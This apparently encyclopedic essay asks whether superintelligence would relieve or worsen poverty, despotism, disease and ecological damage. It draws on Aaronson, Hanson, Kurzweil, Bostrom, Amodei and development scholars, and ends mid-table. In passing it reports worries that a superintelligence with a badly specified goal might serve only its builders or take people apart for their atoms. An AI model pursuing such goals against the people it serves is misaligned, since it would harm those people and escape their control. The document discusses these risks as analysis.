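# Would the Singularity solve or worsen poverty, despotism, disease and ecological collapse?

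## The question and how it was posed in 2008

The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive technological change too fast for people to predict the results from past experience. Most people who expect it also expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Optimists think such machines would end poverty and disease, repair the environment and weaken tyranny. Critics doubt that technology alone would solve these problems, and some think it would make them worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the economist Robin Hanson covered much of this disagreement in a short exchange of blog posts in 2008.

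### Three senses of the word

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his late colleague John von Neumann had talked of technology accelerating towards an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) proposed a mechanism. A machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, instead described the Singularity as the point at which existing models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than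 people is in control.

By 2007, "Singularity" referred to several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007) separated them into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one. The school of accelerating change, to which he assigned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own progress, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The intelligence-explosion school adopts Good's loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process hits physical limits. The third school, Vinge's, holds that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind.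 Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being at least as smart.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims contradict one another, although the modest ones support one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that prediction will still work after smarter-than-human minds arrive and that those minds will not speed up the trend.

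An exponential curve such as 2^t grows without bound but never reaches infinity at any finite date. A true singularity needs a steeper curve, and Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Growth can be this steep if, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty. But the gains can also shrink. If a system first improves by half its starting level, and each later step adds half as much as the step before, it can keep improving forever without exceeding twice its starting level. Walsh, an AI researcher, thought something like this quite likely. He still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so on his view superhuman AI could arrive without runaway growth, and with milder effects on society than either optimists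 or pessimists predict.

The definition of the Singularity can settle the question about poverty and disease before anyone looks at evidence. If the strong horizon claim is true, the question has no answer that a human could find. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this problem in *The Singularity* by defining a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of machines, which implies nothing about anybody's income. Aaronson's usage had the opposite problem, because it made the Singularity cure disease by definition. When a reader pressed him, he explained that he had been talking about overcoming mortality, misery and the other tragedies of the human condition. The definition at the head of this section uses only the modest horizon claim, that past experience becomes a poor guide, though perhaps not a useless one, and it leaves the outcome open.

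### What Aaronson and Hanson said

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the Singularity as a coming period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil extended the exponential trends he saw in computing and many other fields and predicted that it would arrive in about 2045. He expected people to upload their brains to computers and escape death.

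Aaronson reviewed Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far* and was more sympathetic to its hopes than his title suggests. He wrote that if a button would rid the world of loneliness, disease and death, he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing it. He also thought that better technology was the only plausible remedy for the harm that technology does. But he disputed Kurzweil's trend lines. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional setbacks, while Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories against a backdrop of malice, stupidity, and greed".

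He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. Easier questions had to come first, and nobody could answer those. A goal that far away might turn out to be the wrong one. Other people were already saying what was worth saying. He gave some weight to the Doomsday Argument, the argument that if we are typical of all the humans who will ever live, a vast human future is improbable. Finally, based on his own time in AI research, he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", a guess he later admitted was wrong.

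Aaronson turned to present conditions only at the end. He described a world that was using up its resources, ruining its oceans and heating its climate, where technology was "often powerless to solve the most basic problems", millions died for trivial reasons, and democracy was not clearly winning over despotism. He suggested that a reasonable first step might be to bring the Enlightenment to the great majority of people it had not yet reached.

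In his reply, *Aaronson on Singularity*, Hanson conceded that hand-coded AI looked hard and far off, that the arrival of AI "need not fix despotism, death, poverty, or ecological collapse", and that people might well prefer to complete the Enlightenment before new technology disrupts them. But he objected that preferences do not decide the order of events, and said the reason to study the Singularity was to avoid being "blind-sided" by whatever does happen. The version that worried him was whole brain emulation, in which engineers copy a human brain into software that then thinks as the brain did. He expected it within half a century or so. Plenty of people might work on building it, he thought, but hardly anyone was taking it into account when thinking about future poverty, ecology, population or despotism. He thought it deserved more attention than global warming.

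The AI that people use now learns from data and came from neither of the routes Hanson discussed, hand-coding and emulation. This weakens his forecast but not his concession about the four problems, because how a machine was made has little bearing on whether its owners share what it produces.

### Separating the questions

Aaronson and Yudkowsky were often answering different questions. Most of Aaronson's post, and most of the argument beneath it, was about whether and when the Singularity is coming. Yudkowsky told him there that he was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Each of them spent only a sentence or two on what the Singularity would do to poverty or despotism, and they hardly disagreed about it. A third question is what people ought to do first. Hanson treated it as nearly pointless, which seems hasty. Vinge believed that competition would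 make the Singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, but he still thought that people could set its initial conditions and so make a less harmful version more likely.

Being right about when the Singularity will happen doesn't make someone right about its effects. Aaronson's mistake about timing neither strengthens nor weakens his remark about powerless technology, and Kurzweil could correctly predict the year superintelligence arrives and still be wrong about what it does for the poor.

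Claims about the effects also vary in strength. The claim that superintelligence *could* solve poverty means that in at least one realistic course of events, the means would exist and people would choose to use them, so a single plausible path is enough to establish it. The claim that it *would* solve poverty *by default* means that this would happen under the owners, governments and incentives likely to be in place, with no special effort to steer the technology towards the poor. The claim that it would *certainly* solve poverty means that this would happen in every realistic course of events, including those in which the people in control do not care, so a single plausible failure is enough to refute it. The claim about the default is the hard one to assess because it requires some estimate of how likely the various paths are, and it is usually the one people are arguing about.

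Hanson's "need not fix" denies only that a good outcome is certain, so a reader could accept it and still put the odds of one at nine in ten. The remark about powerless technology is a stronger claim, because it concerns what tends to happen. ScentOfViolets, one of Aaronson's readers, went further, arguing that technology had been able to relieve a good deal of misery for some time, but people did not want to use it for that. This reader predicted that some people would live extremely long and healthy lives while many others still lacked indoor plumbing. Claims about harm also vary in strength. It is easy to show that AI could entrench a dictatorship, but this does not establish that it would do so by default.

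### The four problems today

Extreme poverty means living below the World Bank's international poverty line, which has been $3 a day since June 2025. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people below it at 811 million in 2026, about one person in ten, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Broad economic growth in East and South Asia caused most of the decline. Progress has slowed badly over the past decade, and the bank projects that without stronger growth per person, the number will be higher in 2030 than it is today. The line is so low that people who move from $2.90 a day to $3.10 are no longer counted but are still very poor.

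Despotism is rule by a person or group whom the governed cannot remove or restrain. The nearest measure is the share of people living under autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 74% of humanity, or 6 billion people, at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. A large part of the rise comes from classifying India as an autocracy, and Our World in Data lists India's 1.4 billion people among those who have lost democratic rights. Counting India as a democracy would lower the share to about 57%. The 74% includes countries with flawed elections as well as those with no meaningful elections. Nord and colleagues place 28% of humanity in the harshest category, closed autocracy, which is closer to despotism in the strict sense. On any of these counts, events since 2008 have supported Aaronson's doubt about democracy more than his doubt about AI.

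Hanson's list had "death" where the usual list has disease, the part of it that health statistics can track. An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Proven, cheap measures such as vaccines, treatment for severe malnutrition and skilled care at birth, together with decent health care, could have prevented most of those deaths. So most child deaths could already be prevented without superintelligence, but by default millions of these preventable deaths still happen each year, even though deaths under five have fallen by more than half since 2000. By contrast, doctors have no cure for dementia and many cancers, and applying more intelligence to research might help a great deal.

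Ecological collapse here means the loss of climate stability, species and ecosystems on a scale that undermines the life depending on them. The usual summary is a set of nine planetary boundaries, limits within which scientists judge that the Earth's natural systems stay stable and resilient. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in its Planetary Health Check (2026), finds that humanity has crossed seven of them. Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'* (2026) lists the seven: climate change, the integrity of the living world, land use, fresh water, nutrient flows, synthetic substances and, since 2025, ocean acidity. The ozone layer and airborne particles remain within safe limits globally. Crossing a boundary means that the risk of serious and irreversible damage is rising, not that collapse has happened or that a date for it is known.

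### Where AI stands, and what could count as evidence

In 2008 Aaronson wrote that one recognisable sign of greater-than-human intelligence would be proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in a second or less. William Newman, replying under Aaronson's post, thought this standard much higher than necessary. He thought machines merely ten or a hundred times better and faster than people at designing and building more effective AIs would be enough to justify the word "singularity". By December 2026 the strongest public AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also help build their successors, but they are still short of superintelligence, since they do not far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

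Nobody can run the Singularity as an experiment, so all the evidence about its effects is indirect. Economists and political theorists can work out what would follow if machines did most of the work, such as whether wages would fall or whether a ruler would still need taxpayers and soldiers. Their models can show that an outcome is possible and which conditions it depends on, but not that those conditions will hold. Historical evidence shows what actually happened with earlier inventions, including how long they took to reach the poor and who gained power from them. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim that technology always helps. But if the horizon idea is right, and cleverer machines would make the future work differently from the past, inventions such as the steam engine may be bad precedents.

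Controlled trials, in which researchers give AI to randomly chosen clinics or schools and compare them with the rest, are the best way to find out whether AI caused a change. But they test today's systems, usually for months, in a small part of an economy that otherwise stays the same. Records of who has AI and what governments do with it come closer to showing what happens by default, although they rarely separate AI's effect from other causes. Physical measurement matters more for the environment than elsewhere, because a felled forest takes decades to grow back however good the planning. Only forecasts and expert surveys give odds for the whole course of events, and their results have differed widely. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, while Aaronson guessed in 2008 that it was centuries away.

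## Why optimists expect superintelligence to solve these problems

Optimists argue that poverty, disease, environmental damage and tyranny persist because people lack the knowledge, cheap energy or skilled labour to end them. They expect superintelligence to solve these problems by supplying all three. It would do research, invent better ways to capture and store energy, run robots and do office work. Few optimists put the argument this baldly, but most rely on some version of it.

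The optimists' argument assumes that a lack of knowledge, energy or labour is more or less the whole obstacle, and how plausible that is depends on the problem. Even rich hospitals can't cure dementia, because nobody knows how. The doubt is whether machines could find a cure quickly, since experiments on ageing brains take years. Doctors already know how to prevent most child deaths, so an optimist has to say that labour is short, meaning nurses, drivers and clinic managers, and that machines could do this work in places without reliable electricity. Ending poverty takes labour and energy too, but the poor must also get a share of what the machines produce. Protecting the climate depends almost entirely on cheap clean energy, which would do less for wild species, because people also clear forests to grow food. The assumption looks weakest for despotism. A lack of scientific discoveries isn't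 what keeps a dictator in power, so an optimist needs a separate reason to think that more knowledge or wealth would remove him.

### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that once a field becomes a matter of processing information, its costs fall exponentially, as the cost of computing has. He expected this to happen to medicine through genetics, and to physical goods through molecular-scale manufacturing, which would make solar panels cheap enough to meet all the world's energy needs. With exponential growth, even a source that supplies only 1% of the world's energy would supply all of it after fewer than seven doublings. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, extends this argument from trends to society. Kurzweil charts long-run gains in literacy, income, life expectancy, renewable energy and democracy, and credits technology with much of the progress.

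Some of these curves are better evidence than others. Solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, and that could well continue. But no similar mechanism makes one new democracy lead to another, and the share of people living under autocracy has risen since 2005. Projecting the fall in extreme poverty forward assumes that the countries where most poor people now live will grow as East and South Asia did.

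In his 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky, then 17, argued that a problem is hard only relative to the intelligence of the mind trying to solve it. A slightly smarter mind would find some problems that now seem impossible obvious, and a much smarter one would find them all obvious. In *Sites*, a mailing-list announcement of the essay, he drew the practical conclusion: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). If he was right, all these problems, including despotism, persist because people don't know how to solve them.

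Two years later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, admitted that large parts of the essay were wrong. He had been sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and be upgraded into one of them. He still thought they would be ethical, but was no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms, perhaps merely for efficiency. He wanted the Singularity anyway, and said that his dedication to it would hardly change whether the odds were 0% or 90%. He fully reversed his position later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the aim of the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. He had stopped assuming that a superintelligence able to solve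 people's problems would do so, which did not require him to doubt its abilities.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve. He named disease, poverty and environmental destruction as things that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology would be capable of eliminating". In his account, better research leads to molecular manufacturing, which supplies the goods and the medicine. He doesn't include despotism among the problems he names. The closest he comes is predicting weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, but a tyrant could use those too.

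Bostrom thought that whether a superintelligence would use its abilities to solve these problems depended on the goal its designers gave it. They might specify the goal badly or build the machine to serve only themselves. He argued that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would keep it, since changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. But the same reasoning implies that a superintelligence built to serve a small group would go on serving that group. He worried less about the exact shares people received. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny portion would give someone a very long and very good life, so people would need to agree only on leaving nobody out, not on a fair division. That makes poverty look easier to end, though abundance alone gives the owners no reason to include everyone.

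### Altman and Hassabis

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* almost explicitly makes the three-step argument. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limiters on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. Robots would supply the labour. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots can then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, they can build more robots, chip plants and data centres. As that happens, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity.

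Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", we could in theory have anything else. Much depends on the governance condition, because research alone cannot produce good governance. Altman recommends making superintelligence cheap and widely available once developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, but his recommendation is no reason to think this will happen. He has since become more cautious. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could be raised as confidence in safety grew. Under such limits, the supply of intelligence would also depend on a political decision.

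Demis Hassabis, co-founder and now chair of Google DeepMind, recalled at Stanford that he told investors in 2010 the company would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). In a 2025 TIME interview, he spoke of potentially curing all diseases and developing new energy sources such as fusion (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he expects "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years (*Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). By July he was writing of an era in which resources no longer limit progress (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*).

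Hassabis makes a more specific case for medicine than for abundance. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape in seconds, a task that used to take laboratories years, and the company has given away about 200 million predicted shapes. McDowell records Hassabis saying at Stanford that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, aims to cut drug discovery from years to months and its cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. The company could then earn its money from diseases of rich countries and find cures for diseases of poor ones without needing a return. New drugs might therefore reach people who cannot pay for the research, but the savings are on finding a drug, and somebody still has to pay to test it on patients and take it to villages. Hassabis also said that it would be wrong for a few people, companies or nations to keep the wider gains, and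 that "we really need answers now" on how to share them.

### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to work out where more intelligence would help and where it would not. Like Altman and Hassabis, he makes his living from AI, and he says that companies praising its benefits can sound like propagandists. He describes what might happen "if everything goes right" in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. He imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

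Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows an argument from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Likewise, the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done with more intelligence, depend on what else the task requires. Once intelligence is plentiful, one of those other requirements becomes the limiting factor.

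He names five such factors. First, the outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being smarter might not help them much. Third, some systems are intrinsically too complex to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further. Fourth, humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power even though it works. Fifth, physical laws limit things such as how densely engineers can pack transistors onto a chip.

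All of these except physical law can loosen over time, because intelligence can work on the limiting factors themselves. Amodei suggests that AI might invent cell cultures that answer questions which now require live animals, or speed up the building of a larger particle accelerator. It might also help improve the clinical trial system, or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He therefore expects the other factors to hold intelligence back at first, but less and less as it finds ways around them. His cell culture example is more convincing than his examples of trial reform, because he assumes the machines do research well, but changing the rules for trials also requires legislators to agree.

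He is most confident about biology. He argues that much of its progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talent could speed these discoveries up tenfold or more. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Successful projects are often small and short of money. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". It would bring prevention or treatment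 of nearly all natural infectious disease, perhaps 95% less cancer, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150.

Waiting for experiments limits how much intelligence can speed up research. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six spent on thinking and designing and four on waiting for cells, animals and patients. Unlimited intelligence could remove only the six years, so development would be at most two and a half times as fast. But researchers could still test many drugs side by side. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

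His evidence for high returns is only suggestive. The same people may keep making discoveries because they are brilliant, or because an early success brings them money, equipment and good students. Missed opportunities are also much easier to see in hindsight. Treatments also lag behind the tools they depend on. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA wherever they chose, but regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023.

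Others think Amodei is too cautious. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AI may be able to learn or simulate most natural systems, which would make intrinsic complexity less of a barrier than Amodei supposes. But Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* also quotes Hassabis as saying that science still needs "real-world loops", in which somebody runs the experiment and checks the hypothesis.

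### A malaria vaccine

Amodei says malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A single-dose vaccine would make eradication much simpler, and researchers are developing such vaccines. The two malaria vaccines that the WHO already recommends take four doses.

The malaria parasite's complexity and a lack of data limit the design of drugs and vaccines. The parasite changes form as it moves from the liver to the blood to the mosquito, and displays different proteins at each stage. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of these proteins, so researchers can start on drugs or vaccines without first spending years in the laboratory determining them. But a protein's shape doesn't show whether an immune response against it will protect a child for years. To learn that, researchers need blood samples and infection records from people. More intelligence could help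 a great deal in choosing which data to collect and in interpreting them.

The speed of the outside world matters most in testing. To learn whether one dose protects for five years, researchers have to wait five years, unless they find something in the blood that reliably predicts protection. They can shorten the early stages of testing by letting infected mosquitoes bite vaccinated adult volunteers and then treating them.

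Trials also get smaller as vaccines get better, which supports Amodei's view that much of their slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. Suppose 20% of unvaccinated children catch malaria in a season. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about 6,000 children in each group if the vaccine prevents 10% of cases, but only about 40 if it prevents 95%. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Safety testing is harder to speed up, because a serious side effect that appears in none of 3,000 vaccinated children could still have a true rate as high as one in a thousand.

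Nothing in physics rules out a single-dose vaccine, but human constraints matter a great deal. Regulators have to approve the vaccine, somebody has to pay for it, health workers have to reach remote districts, and parents have to trust them. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort by governments and charities. He also suggests using a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes and could wipe them out, to avoid treating millions of people one by one. But elsewhere in the essay he observes that individuals tend to adopt new health technologies, while the technologies that society blocks, such as nuclear power, tend to need collective political decisions. A gene drive would replace many individual decisions with a collective one, so by his account it could be harder to get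 accepted than a vaccine.

### Why Amodei treats democracy differently

Amodei expects the nature of AI to favour health and the relief of poverty, though success will still take effort. He sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. Human conflict is adversarial, so AI can help both sides. A malaria parasite can evolve resistance to a drug but cannot use AI, whereas a dictator can buy or build it. AI also seems likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. Amodei describes ways AI might help democrats, but he thinks they would have to fight for that outcome, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Kurzweil, by contrast, counts democracy, income and life expectancy among the things that technology improves.

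Among the other problems, he is surest that AI can invent cures, fairly hopeful about delivering them, and less sure about economic growth, because economies are complex and full of human constraints. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a dream scenario that won't happen by default. He expects AI to make clean energy and carbon removal much cheaper, which would answer many objections to cutting emissions but wouldn't guarantee that governments act.

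Poverty may not belong in the same category as disease. Amodei himself says that corruption and poverty make each other worse and that any plan for development has to take this into account. A corrupt official, much like a dictator, has opponents and something to lose, and could use AI to hide payments or to watch the journalists who look for them. Illegal loggers could use it to avoid patrols. To the extent that poverty and environmental damage continue because somebody profits from them, Amodei's reason for doubting that AI will favour democracy also applies to them.

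## Why better technology need not solve political and social problems

In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published the classic defence of the technological fix, a device that removes a social problem without first changing behaviour or institutions. He argued that social problems are hard because solving them usually means getting millions of people to act differently, whereas a few engineers can build a device. For example, he proposed nuclear plants to desalinate seawater because persuading people to use less water is slow. He also thought that mass production had gone far towards fixing poverty in rich countries by giving workers much of what Marx had wanted for them, without a revolution.

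According to Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?*, Weinberg wanted quick fixes that would at least relieve pain while people worked out more complete solutions. He didn't expect technology to replace social reform. Optimists about superintelligence hope for far more than relief, and critics have four reasons to doubt them. People may already have a remedy and not use it. Their interests may conflict, so a better tool helps both sides. Technology may only strengthen the intentions and abilities that people already have. And the remedy may need many parties to cooperate when each gains by holding out.

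### Remedies that people do not use

ScentOfViolets, the reader who complained in a comment on *The Singularity Is Far* that people leave useful technology unused, hoped for moral rather than technical change. The commenter suggested that people might come to find keeping others in squalor as repugnant as robbing them, and pass laws against it.

A rough calculation suggests that the world has enough wealth to end extreme poverty. If the 811 million people living below $3 a day had no income at all, raising them all to that line would take about $890 billion a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices. That is less than half of 1% of world output, which is around $200 trillion by the same measure. The real shortfall is much smaller, because most of these people earn something. Getting the money to them would be difficult and would add to the cost, but the world could still afford it.

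Another reader, Travis, replied that poverty is the default human condition, which people escape through productive work and functioning markets. He thought the poorest countries had broken societies from which nobody profits. A third, Aaron, answered that oppression is a default condition too, and that dictators' thugs take away anything useful that people build. They disagreed about whom to blame, but both emphasized institutions more than a lack of inventions.

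But whether people use a remedy also depends on its price. A donor who won't give $5,000 to save a stranger's life may well give $50. If machines made clinics and deliveries a hundred times cheaper, help would reach many more people even if people became no more generous. So although unused remedies show that invention alone is not enough, making remedies very cheap could still work.

### Tools that help both sides

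Amodei's main doubt about democracy was that AI can help a dictator as well as his opponents. AI can also help both sides in milder conflicts. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that AI's productivity gains feed arms races. If both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many documents, everyone has more to read and neither is closer to winning.

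A tool rarely helps everyone equally. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner described the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine made harvesting cheaper, but it was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted this. The researchers had worked on what large growers needed, and the machine then made those growers stronger.

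Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, ask whether new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit mainly the rich and powerful. They find the idea plausible, citing examples from military and medical research, but also look for kinds of research that reduce inequality. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* examines the same question over a thousand years. Technology can also favour the weaker side. For example, strong encryption costs a dissident almost nothing, yet a government with thousands of computers may be unable to break it.

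Winner also argued, more boldly, that some technologies more or less require a particular kind of politics. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, while solar panels can work under almost any political arrangement. If the most capable AI can run only in a few enormous data centres, it will be more like the bomb, because whoever controls the data centres will control the AI. AI could therefore shift the balance of power between groups with conflicting interests in either direction, and making it more intelligent does not determine which.

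### Technology as an amplifier

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama spent years in India on projects that used computers to help the poor, and became a sceptic. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) argues for the amplification thesis, which holds that technology magnifies the intentions and capacities people already have, good or bad, and cannot make up for those they lack.

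His main evidence comes from telecentres, rooms in poor villages with computers and usually internet access. Supporters said they would bring education, medical advice and government services, and one paper suggested they could double village incomes. Some people wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Some telecentres did help villagers. For example, a video call to an agricultural expert saved one farmer's okra crop and more than $100, a large sum for someone living on a dollar or two a day. But most telecentres could not earn the $100 or so a month it cost to run them, and many closed within months or years. Those that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

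Toyama attributes the failures to differences in access, capacity and motivation. Telecentres usually opened in the busy, upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste people out. To illustrate capacity, he imagines a university researcher and a very poor farmer who each have a day to raise money for charity using only a computer and the internet. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, confidence and useful friends. Motivation mattered too, as the main users of village computers were young men who played games and watched films. Toyama doesn't blame them, since office workers don't spend their evenings on career advice either.

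Technology that only multiplies what people can produce doesn't make the poor worse off. If a tool doubles everyone's output, someone who produced 10 units now produces 20, and someone who produced 1 now produces 2. The gap grows from 9 to 18, but the poorer person has twice as much as before. Toyama also says that the rich get *proportionately* richer, which requires them to have better tools or make more use of them. Because extreme poverty means living below a fixed line, amplification could end it while making inequality much worse. But amplification does almost nothing for people whose capacity is close to zero, and it makes a corrupt official more harmful.

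A reply to Toyama in Boston Review credits rapid technological progress with helping to cut absolute poverty from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. This is a good answer to the view that technology has done little for the poor, but a weaker one to the amplification thesis, because poverty fell most in East and South Asia, where growing economies could put the technology to use. Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering* points out that most technology projects fail even in Silicon Valley, so they should be judged by how much the successes achieve. Toyama responded in a later talk, AAAS's *Technological Amplification in International Development*, that projects with a meaningful large-scale effect are extremely rare.

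The thesis has two weaknesses. First, it is easier to find a capable, motivated person behind a telecentre that has succeeded than to predict which telecentres will succeed, and Toyama himself calls the research on telecentres limited in rigour and scale. Second, technology seems in some cases to have changed what people wanted. Toyama cites evidence that cable television gave rural women in India more power, and that programmes with urban values changed attitudes in the countryside.

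AI might also supply some of the missing capacity. A village computer was of little use to someone who could not read a European language, but a machine that speaks a farmer's own language and diagnoses crop disease from a photograph requires much less skill to use. If machines could do most of a nurse's or a teacher's work, Toyama's point about capacity would be much weaker. His point about intentions would still hold, because having machines that can run a clinic would not make a health minister want to open one.

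### When each party gains by holding out

Suppose a hundred countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 10, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all of them cut, each pays 10 and gets 100. But a country that holds out saves 10 and loses only 1. Each therefore does better by leaving the cuts to the others, and they can all fail to act even if they understand this perfectly.

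Technology can remove the need for a treaty, but only if it lowers the cost of cutting emissions far enough. If a cut costs less than 1, each country gains by making it whatever the others do. If the cost falls only from 10 to 2, a treaty becomes much cheaper to honour but is still necessary. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the hopeful version of this argument, in which climate talks are a fight over who bears the burden, and there will be no burden to share if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, because every country will want it.

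Better technology helps more with clean electricity than with removing carbon dioxide from the air. A country that builds a solar farm can sell the electricity, but one that captures carbon dioxide pays the full cost while the whole world shares the benefit. It therefore has a reason to wait for others to act unless capture becomes extremely cheap. Protecting forests is harder still, because whoever clears one gains farmland, while much of the loss falls on other people and species.

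### When technological fixes work

In *Nature* in 2008, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for technological fixes. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules as a way for policy makers to judge where such fixes belong and what to expect of them. Sarewitz and Nelson started by comparing vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Researchers have worked a great deal on both, but their innovations have done much more for vaccination, according to the blog post *Three rules for technological fixes*.

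The first rule is that the technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect linking the problem to the solution. A vaccine sets off an immune response whoever gives the injection, while the success of a reading method depends on the teacher, the pupil and the home. Second, people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. They can agree much more easily on whether a child caught measles than on whether a school taught her to read well. Third, research helps most when it improves a standard technology that already works. Vaccine researchers have had one for generations, but teachers of reading have nothing comparable.

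The rules favour disease most and despotism least:

| Problem | Does the technology contain the cause and effect? | Can people agree on whether it worked? | Is there a working technology to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | Partly: better seeds raise harvests, but incomes also depend on markets and governments | Mostly, by counting people below a fixed line | Partly: seeds, phones and payment systems |
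| Despotism | No: tools depend on who uses them | No: rulers and opponents disagree | No |
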